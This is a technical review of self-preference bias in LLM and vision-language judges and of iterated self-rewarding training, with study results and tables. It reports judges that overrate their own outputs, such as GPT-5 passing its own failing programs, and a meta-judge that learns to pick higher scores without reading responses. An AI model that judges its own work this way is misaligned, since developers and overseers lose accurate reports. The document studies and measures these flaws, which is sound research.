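Objective criteria do not always remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked text judges whether programs would pass individual tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass for 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, about 20 times the average of 1.9% for programs from other model families. For most other judges, this ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2.

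Strong models' errors are harder to detect, which could explain part of GPT-5's result. But when Pombal and colleagues included only tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program. This may be because GPT-5 misunderstands a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it checks it. Such a misunderstanding would also affect preference training on pairs of its own answers.

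They also tested the familiarity explanation with nine open judges. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own programs as in the others. Perplexity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias, although a judge's own programs may have been the most predictable even within that quarter. On medical conversations, the same ratio was only 1.03.

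Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal in quality. They measured how often each of 20 text models chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. The difference ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

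Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so that baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It therefore corrects for inconsistency, but not for a style that every judge rates highly. If most judges rate LongCat's answers highly, LongCat will appear to favour itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer.

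Four models with high self-preference showed 31.5% less measured bias on average when they were asked separately which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and a majority vote decided the verdict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects. Judging each criterion separately could also help when both answers come from the same model, but the four-model experiment didn't test that.

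Preference for related models also appears when people provide the reference labels. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments of text responses in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge and a writer from the same model family, the judge favoured the writer's responses more than people did. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness. To examine the cause, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds the judge's token probabilities to its statistical model and checks how much of the family preference they account for.

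### Labels that name the author

A judge may also change its score because the prompt names the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and all ten then scored the selections. This kept the wording the same for every author.

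When the judges were not told who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and excluded two judges that placed at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true author made no significant difference to the score.

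The effect of a label also depended on what the judge was scoring. When the same models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, yet the judges didn't favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. But the models chose story elements from prewritten sentences and didn't write the wording themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges favour text to which they assign high probability.

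For training, the simplest precaution is to use neutral names such as "Response 1" and "Response 2". Calling both responses "your own" favors neither in a direct comparison, but it could raise both scores when the model judges them separately. This matters if the developer keeps only responses above a fixed score.

### Philautia-Eval and image captions

Philautia-Eval, from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these measurements for multimodal judges. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, giving 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

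Some judges give higher scores than others and some models write better captions, so raw averages would be misleading. Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with one row per writer and one column per judge. They standardised each column to remove differences in how high the judges score overall, then each row to remove differences in caption quality. When a model judges its own captions, a positive result means that it rated them higher than the twelve judges did on average, after these adjustments.

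All twelve models had positive scores, both with and without references. The table shows some of them.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

These values are in standard deviations, not points on the original scale. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, so InternVL was almost alone in rating its captions as it did. A small difference in raw scores could still produce a value that high if the other judges agreed closely. The values also depend on which judges are included. Removing LLaVA-1.5, which rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions unusually low, raised Qwen2.5-VL's value with references from 0.49 to 0.93.

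In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the image. Most other judges gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may have scored it highly because the wording was familiar, or because it made the same visual mistake again when judging it. Koyama and colleagues suggest that models favour captions they find probable, but they didn't test this explanation, and their results cover only captioning.

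A judge that adds the same bonus to all its own captions would get a high score in Philautia-Eval, but the bonus wouldn't affect how it ranks two of its own captions, since both receive it. A developer therefore can't use these scores to work out how many labels in a self-judged dataset are wrong.

### When familiarity matters in training

Self-preference can affect training directly when a developer adds answers from an outside model to the pool. Developers often include these answers because they may contain something the model couldn't have written, but a model acting as its own judge may reject them for the same reason. In the test of equally good answers, LongCat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time. If a developer built training pairs from such comparisons and kept only those where the two verdicts matched, at least 74% of the labels would favour LongCat's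 own answers.

When all the answers come from the model itself, the main risk is a loss of variety. Suppose 70% of its answers say that a mug contains coffee and the rest say something else. If the judge always prefers the more typical of two samples, it chooses an answer that says coffee whenever at least one sample does, which happens $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ of the time. DPO then reinforces that answer, whether or not it is correct.

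A preference for typical text can also be useful. Responses sampled at a high temperature tend to contain more invented details, so a judge that favours the more probable response may reject some hallucinations. CSR includes the model's probability for the response in its reward for a similar purpose. The bias does most harm when the image shows something unusual, because the correct answer is less likely to be the familiar one.

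These effects on training are inferences from how judges behave in evaluation. None of the studies in this section trained a model on its own verdicts and measured how much familiarity had influenced the labels. SIMA's comparison with human choices doesn't show this either, because we don't know which position the greedy responses occupied. Greedy responses are usually the more probable ones, so LLaVA's tendency to choose response 1 could have favoured familiar text or disfavoured it.

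A developer can measure the effect by computing the average log-probability of both responses in a sample of training pairs, with the image included, and having people label the same pairs. A logistic regression can then predict the judge's verdict from the human choice and the differences in average log-probability, length and position. If the judge still favours the more probable response after these adjustments, familiarity or something closely related to it is probably influencing the labels.

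## What changes over repeated training rounds

When a model judges its own responses round after round, a small bias in its verdicts can build up. The bias affects which responses training reinforces, and the resulting model then writes and judges the responses for the next round. Real improvements can build up the same way, so the question is which grows faster.

### How a small bias builds up

Suppose a model describes photographs of mugs and invents a spoon in 10% of its descriptions. When only one of two descriptions mentions the spoon, the judge picks that one with probability $q = 0.6$. If DPO fits these labels exactly, it multiplies the odds of an invented spoon by

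$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5. With the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the factor would be about 58, but real training stops long before an exact fit. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention an invented spoon in three cases. In the middle column, the judge's preference for the spoon also rises from 60% to 65%, then 70%, then 75%.

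| Rounds completed | Same judge, reference updated each round | Judge's bias grows, reference updated | Same judge, original model kept as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 27% | 42% | 14% |
| 4 | 36% | 68% | 14% |

The bias accumulates even if the judge never changes, because each round starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the new reference. Keeping the original model as the reference stops this, but it limits improvements just as much.

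### Telling the outcomes apart

Repeated rounds can lead to four outcomes, and more than one can occur in the same run.

| Outcome | What the logged figures show |
|---|---|
| Improvement | Outside evaluations improve after controlling for length, and the judge agrees with people at least as often as before |
| Saturation | Outside scores level off, ties become more common, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrinks |
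| Drift in the responses | A trait such as length or the number of objects named keeps moving in one direction without a matching gain in quality |
| Drift in the judge | The average score, tie rate or share of first-slot wins changes on a fixed set of responses |

The average score that a model gives its own responses can rise because the responses improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. To distinguish the two, researchers can score one fixed set of responses with each round's judge, which isolates changes in the judge. They can also score each round's responses with a fixed outside judge to isolate changes in the responses.

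In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of Yuan and colleagues' method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, and the responses drifted. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Rounds completed | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
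|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The first round improved both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. After that, the raw rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell almost to where it had started. The changes in win rate after the first round are close to sampling error, but responses grew longer by more than sampling error would explain.

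### Evidence that the judge can improve

Yuan and colleagues reported the best-known favourable result, comparing the judgments of each of their Llama 2 models with human rankings. $M_1$ had trained on examples of judging, while $M_2$ and $M_3$ received no new ones.

| Measure | Baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
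| Prompts with every response in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Responses scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because judging is a form of instruction following, which the DPO rounds had strengthened. But training on judging examples raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points, while the two DPO rounds added only 3.0. The test set contained 541 responses, or roughly 500 pairs, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 3.5 points. The gain from the DPO rounds is therefore good evidence that the judge did not get worse, but weaker evidence that it improved.

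Some other abilities declined over the same rounds. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions; from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge; and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 69%. The training prompts had little to do with these tests, so the self-judge could rarely penalise the decline.

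Multimodal models have also improved over repeated rounds, scoring higher after CSR's three rounds and ISR-DPO's nine than at the start. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct to judge, using reasoning the model generated itself in each round. Its score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538 by the fourth round, after which returns diminished. That method trains only the judge and does not use DPO.

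*VICO* (2026) reports saturation in a related multimodal loop. One component rewrites visual tasks for a model to solve, and it earns the highest reward when the model passes about half the time. As the model improved, fewer of the rewritten tasks had a pass rate between 35% and 65%. Accuracy rose through the fourth round and dipped slightly in the fifth. The study is about the supply of suitable tasks rather than self-assigned labels, but self-judged training similarly runs short of useful preference pairs when a model's responses to a prompt all become about equally good.

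### Training the judge on its own judgments

If the judge improves only as a side effect, one next step is to train it directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did this with its meta-judge, using 5,000 prompts per round.

For each prompt, the method selected the response whose eleven scores varied most. The meta-judge received the question, the response, the scoring rubric and two of the judgments, and chose the more accurate judgment. The method discarded pairs whose chosen judgment was too long. DPO then trained the model on the remaining judgment pairs and on pairs of responses.

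The meta-judge's choices changed sharply after one round of this training.

| Meta-judge's choice | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The first judgment, when the scores are equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| The first judgment, when the scores differ | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| The first judgment, in all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |

By the second round, two rules describe most of the model's choices between judgments: pick the one with the higher score, and if the scores are equal, pick the first. Neither rule requires reading the response being judged. Swapping the order mostly cancels the preference for the first judgment, since two judgments that each win once get equal credit, but it doesn't affect the preference for higher scores, which doesn't depend on order. Training on these pairs therefore taught the judge to give higher scores whether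 or not the responses deserved them.

The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Every judge in this comparison scored responses written by the original Llama model, so the increase came from drift in the judge rather than better responses.

The developers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They report that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third. In the last two rounds, they trained only on pairs of responses. The next table shows how the model did in both roles. Agreement excludes ties, and the GPT-4 column uses the best and worst of seven responses. The last column shows results for Yuan and colleagues' method with the same kind of length control but no meta-judge.

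| Rounds completed | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate without the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 73.5% | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 62.0% | 68.8% | 27.85% | 26.93% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 32.66% | 30.38% |
| 3 | 65.2% | 76.8% | 35.45% | 34.87% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 79.3% | 39.44% | 35.49% |

The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and then fell back to about where it began, while its agreement with GPT-4 kept rising. The developers suggest that this is because the model's responses had become less like the human-written ones in the test. The figures for agreement with people are uncertain by about four points, so even the peak may be partly due to chance. A judge that was moving closer to GPT-4's preferences would also produce this pattern, and GPT-4 supplied the win rates too.

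### Why answers improved under a biased judge

The answers kept improving even though the judge inflated its scores, partly because response pairs depend only on the order of the scores. If the judge adds half a point to every score, the best and worst of the seven responses stay the same, and so does the training data.

After training, the judge also started to give fractional scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, even though the prompt asks for whole numbers. These scores are all high but still distinguish one response from another.

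The meta-judge's bias toward the first slot could not directly affect the later rounds either. The method used the meta-judge only to train the judge, so its influence ended with the second round, except for what the model had already learned. The judge gave each response a score instead of choosing between slots, so its scores could not depend on which response came first.

The developers also intervened between rounds, choosing which training checkpoint to keep and raising the length-control setting $\rho$ from 0 to 0.32 and then 0.4. The improvement therefore does not show what would have happened if the loop had run unattended.

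It is unclear how much the judge training contributed. The two methods were only 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and most of the final 4-point advantage appeared in the fourth, which trained only the responder. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

### Scores near the ceiling

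Score inflation is harmful when it pushes responses against the top of the scale. Suppose the judge scores each response eleven times, giving it a 4 or a 5 each time, and averages the scores. In the first row below, the better response gets a 5 in 60% of judgments and the worse one in 40%. In the second row, the judge has become more lenient towards both, but the difference in their log-odds is the same.

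| Chance of a 5, better and worse response | Tied averages | Correct order when not tied | Correct minus incorrect labels, per original pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 11% | 86% | 0.65 |
| 97.7% and 95% | 51% | 72% | 0.22 |

When almost every judgment is a 5, the top score, half the pairs are dropped as ties. The labels on the rest are less accurate because a single stray 4 can determine which response wins. The expected first DPO step per original pair, relative to the step with perfect labels, falls to about a third of its earlier size. Sampling more judgments would reduce both the ties and the errors, but would take increasing amounts of compute.

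*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that responses approached the maximum score as training progressed, which made further improvement hard to detect. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests a finer scoring system or direct comparison of responses as possible remedies.

The responses can also become more alike, and changing the scale won't fix that. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its initial size. Drift in the self-judge's scoring can't fully explain this, because the scores came from an outside model, although GPT-4o-mini's scale also has a ceiling.

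They also link the shrinking gap to the size of DPO's updates. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, they show that

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. The left side is the direction in which DPO pushes the model, so the update vanishes as the two representations converge. The proof treats each response as fully determined by its representation, which is a simplification. Similar representations also need not mean equal quality. "There are three mugs" and "There are four mugs" may be close together inside the model even though only one is correct, and in that case a useful training signal becomes weak.

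### Consistency between consecutive models

One way to limit drift is to learn less from a round's labels when the previous model would have ranked the responses differently. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, developed such a method for text models of about 7 billion parameters. Its reward is not a verdict in words. Each response $y$ gets

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

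which measures how much more probable the response has become since the initial model $\pi_0$. The method works as follows:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank the five responses by this reward.
3. A consistency rate $C$ records the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.
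4. DPO trains on the current model's best and worst response with weight $C$, and on the same pair with the labels reversed with weight $1-C$.

Five responses make ten pairs. If the two models agree on eight of them, $C = 0.8$. The opposing labels partly cancel, so at the start of training the gradient is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times its usual size. It falls to zero once the model's implied preference for the chosen response reaches 80%, whereas under plain DPO it never reaches zero.

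The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests, with and without the consistency term. Both columns use the probability-based reward.

| DPO rounds completed | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding began to decline after one round and had lost more than 12 points by the fifth. CREAM levelled off after three rounds and then lost about one point. With the weaker Llama 2, the plain method dropped from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.5%. When these small models judged in words instead, performance fell starting in the first DPO round, so Yuan and colleagues' result with a 70-billion-parameter model may not hold for small ones.

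Inconsistent rankings help explain the collapse. In plain self-rewarding, the models before and after the first DPO round ranked only 39% of response pairs in the same order, less than the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. With CREAM, they agreed on 73% of pairs, rising to 92% a round later.

High consistency is only limited evidence that a label is correct, though, because two consecutive models can also agree when they share a bias or when training barely changed the model. If both usually count four mugs in a photograph of three, CREAM will treat the wrong label as reliable. The method also uses one consistency rate for the whole dataset, so it weakens the training signal from every pair equally instead of singling out the doubtful ones.

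### Agreement between two signals in one model

After a round of DPO, a model can rank a pair of responses in two ways: by its verdict as a judge, or by the reward implicit in DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Zhou, Guo and colleagues measured how often the two rankings disagree. When they trained Mistral-7B with plain self-rewarding, the rankings disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, which is about the rate expected by chance.

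Their method, SCIR, starts with unlabelled pairs of responses and labels them during training. At each step, it computes both preferences, averaging the judge's over two prompt templates and both response orders. It applies the DPO loss only if the two preferences agree. A second loss pulls each preference towards the other whenever the other is more than 70% confident. The labels come from the current model, so they can change within a round.

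Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%. With plain self-rewarding, the rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% in the first round, then fell back to 10.7% by the third. Using labels from an outside reward model gave 15.9%. SCIR's answers also doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters, which the length-controlled rate is meant to account for.

It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. Removing any one component lowered the final win rate by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. But those tests reran only the last round, starting from a model that had already completed two rounds of the full method, so they probably understate each component's contribution.

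Agreement between the two signals is weaker evidence that they are correct once training rewards it. Before training, agreement works somewhat like a second opinion. Afterwards, the signals may agree because one was trained to copy the other, including its mistakes. The more important check is accuracy on an outside test of judging, which improved along with agreement in these experiments.

### Judging one step at a time

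A long answer can be partly right, so a single verdict on it is hard to make accurately and hard to learn from. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a text-only mathematics model judge each step of a solution separately. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the chosen response, and the one that wins the fewest becomes the rejected response. The model then continues from the chosen step. If all six candidates have the same number of wins, it goes back one step and tries again.

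Both responses in a pair share all the earlier steps, so the label applies to a short piece of text rather than a whole solution. The researchers compared this method with judging whole solutions, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests before and after three rounds of DPO.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
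| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Two of the six tests are so small that one question is worth 3.3 points on one and 2.5 on the other. Eight more correct answers on these two tests account for about four-fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's improvement in average score. Its accuracy on the four larger tests rose by only 0.8 to 2.3 points.

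The judge's accuracy stayed almost constant over the three rounds. It fell from 92.8% to 92.2% for the smaller model, and started and ended at 95.6% for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as a slight fall and recovery, but with 500 test pairs the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The test also contains only pairs on which OpenAI's o1 and a separate reward model agreed, so it probably leaves out many close pairs. Outside models also supplied the judge's initial training.

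The responses still drifted when the model judged individual steps. On one test, the larger model's solutions fell from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step length grew from 61 to 97 units. The model was putting more into each step, which may be efficient but gives the judge more to assess at once.

### Using earlier and later models

Wang, Wang and colleagues address the shrinking gap between responses by including the initial model's responses when building preference pairs. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen response is the highest-scoring of the current model's seven. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of all fourteen, which will often come from the initial model.

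The method then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs. That model writes seven more responses, and if the current model scores one of them above its own best response, that one becomes the new chosen response. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs. Because each round requires two training runs, the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of plain self-rewarding.

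Two text-only models scored higher with the new method than with the plain one. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for the plain method, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.5.

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses doesn't correct the judge, since the current model still assigns every score. Pairing new chosen responses with old rejected ones can also strengthen an existing drift. If the current model writes longer descriptions than the initial one, the chosen responses will tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and training will lengthen the descriptions further. A fixed set of poor examples also becomes less useful once the model no longer makes the mistakes in them.

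### A theory of self-rewarding and its assumptions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but for a different reward from the one a self-judge provides. Their reward is the log-probability that the current model gives its own response:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

There is no judge prompt and no verdict in words. In the ideal version of the update, with the previous model as the reference, each response's new probability is proportional to

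$$\pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely responses more likely. Suppose a model shown three mugs answers "four" with probability 0.60, "three" with probability 0.30 and something else with probability 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to 1.

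| Rounds completed | "Four" | "Three" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

The ranking of the responses never changes. Repeated training rounds make the model more likely to give its top-ranked answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The main theorem covers training on a finite sample of $n$ prompts per round, with a squared-error version of DPO. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the most probable response after $T$ rounds, according to the model itself. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the model gives this response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

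$$\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where } B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The quantities in the bound are also its main assumptions:

- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its own favourite response, on any prompt and in any round, and it must be above zero.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds, so there can be no exact ties.
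- $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$ over prompts, which is large when the initial model is unsure of its favourite responses.

The theorem also assumes that the set of models training can reach includes the ideal solution to each update.

Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term of $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. This overstates the benefit, because all the rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting point, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so $B_T$ lies between $1/\sqrt{c}$ and $2/\sqrt{c}$. A starting model that is very unsure on some prompts still weakens the guarantee through $c$, however long training continues.

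The guarantee also concerns only the model's confidence, so a model that answers "four" with a probability near 1 to every photograph of three mugs satisfies it despite being wrong. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that responds to the order, length or style of two candidates, because these affect the reward only through the model's probabilities.

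## Strengthening or replacing the self-judge

If a model's labels for its own responses prove too weak, a developer can train the model to judge better, give it outside evidence, or stop using its verdicts. The best choice depends on why the labels fail. A model that produces too many ties or handles the judging format badly may only need training in judging. A model that misreads images may keep misreading them however much it is trained to judge, so it needs evidence from another source.

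### Teaching a copy of the model to judge

In *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, on 113,000 examples of judging. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and most of the scores, and about 15,000 of the pairwise examples came with human preferences or corrections. The researchers tested the critic on 2,000 pairs of responses from different models. Leaving out ties, the 7-billion-parameter version's agreement with people rose from 64.0% to 72.2%, close to GPT-4o's 73.4%. The 72-billion-parameter version started higher, at 70.8%, and rose to 73.6%.

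The researchers used the smaller critic for three rounds of DPO. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote five responses to each prompt, the critic compared every pair in both orders, and the best and worst responses overall became the training pair. They repeated this with two other judges: a copy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B without critic training, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Original model | Untrained copy as judge | Human-preference reward model | LLaVA-Critic as judge |
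|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 100.3 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| WildVision | 54.0 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Video captions | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| MM-Hal (hallucination) | 3.19 | 3.79 | 4.01 | 3.91 |

The untrained copy achieved 82% to 95% of the critic's improvement on the first four benchmarks, which test open-ended answers about images. Video captions were the only benchmark where it achieved almost none. Training on 113,000 judging examples therefore added fairly little for a developer who mainly wants better visual conversation. Even that small advantage is hard to interpret, because the critic had learned GPT-4o's verdicts on evaluation prompts taken from several of these benchmarks, which GPT models usually grade. No run used random labels, so we can't tell from the table how much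 of the shared improvement came from any judge's choices.

The critic starts as a copy of the model it labels, but it learns from GPT-4o and people and then stays fixed, so it is effectively an outside judge. It also has to be weighed against paying for GPT-4o instead, which Xiong and colleagues estimated would cost about $690 for all three rounds.

Xiong and colleagues' comparison on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that which labels work best depends on the goal. The critic's labels raised the WildVision score from 20.4 to 29.2, while SIMA, CSR and RLAIF-V all ended at 20.0 or lower. On MM-Hal, RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks raised the score from 1.94 to 3.04, while the critic's labels raised it only to 2.07. SIMA scored 1.81, below the original model, although its own paper reported an improvement on that benchmark. Xiong and colleagues had to use a different version of GPT-4 as the grader,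 so small differences on MM-Hal are weak evidence.

### Making pairs with a known winner

A developer without a stronger model or human preferences can train a judge by deliberately damaging good answers. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) does this with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 100,000 image questions.

For captions and other long answers, the model writes a response and then rewrites it with a meaningful error, such as a changed number or colour, while keeping the style and length. The original is treated as the better response. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five of these answers agree, the most common one is preferred over a different answer chosen at random.

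The current judge then compares each pair in both orders. If it picks the known winner both times, the method keeps the judge's written reasoning and verdict as a training example. The first judge passed this test on 19% of the data and the fourth-round judge on 43%.

The construction replaces human labels with the assumption that adding an error makes an answer worse. This can work even if some of the original answers are wrong. Suppose the model counts the mugs correctly in 60% of its original answers, and editing a wrong count produces the right one a fifth of the time. The label is then correct on 60% of pairs and wrong on 8%. In the other 32%, both answers are wrong and the label is arbitrary.

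Training works better when the two answers in a pair differ in little besides accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a small scoring head on a frozen Qwen3-VL model to prefer human captions to the model's own captions of the same images. The head got only 36% of pairs right on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, presumably because it had learned differences in length and style. Heads trained on captions with one altered fact did far better.

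Four rounds of training changed the Llama judge's accuracy as follows.

| Benchmark and category | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 29.7% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 59.0% | 59.1% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 50.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% |
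| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% | 64.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7% | 32.9% | 66.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% | 87.2% |

Picking at random would score about 50%, so the two largest gains mostly brought the judge up from below chance. The improvement on visual questions is more convincing. Hallucination accuracy also fell from 52.9% in the second round to 42.6% in the third, then rose again in the fourth. Safety hardly changed, and the researchers note that they never had the model write harmful answers to learn from.

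Majority answers made better training data than correct answers did. The judge trained on them scored 8.6% higher (in relative terms) on VL-RewardBench reasoning and 9.5% higher on visual questions. This was partly because more majority pairs survived the filter, but a gap remained when the researchers matched the amounts of data. They suspect that a correct verdict often comes with poor reasoning. In one of their examples, the judge picks the right response for its style and misses a transcription error in the other. A majority answer can still be wrong, though, if most of the answers share the same misreading.

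This option is the closest to self-judgment, since one model produces the answers, the errors and the reasoning. It mainly requires compute. The researchers trained a judge but didn't use its labels for preference training.

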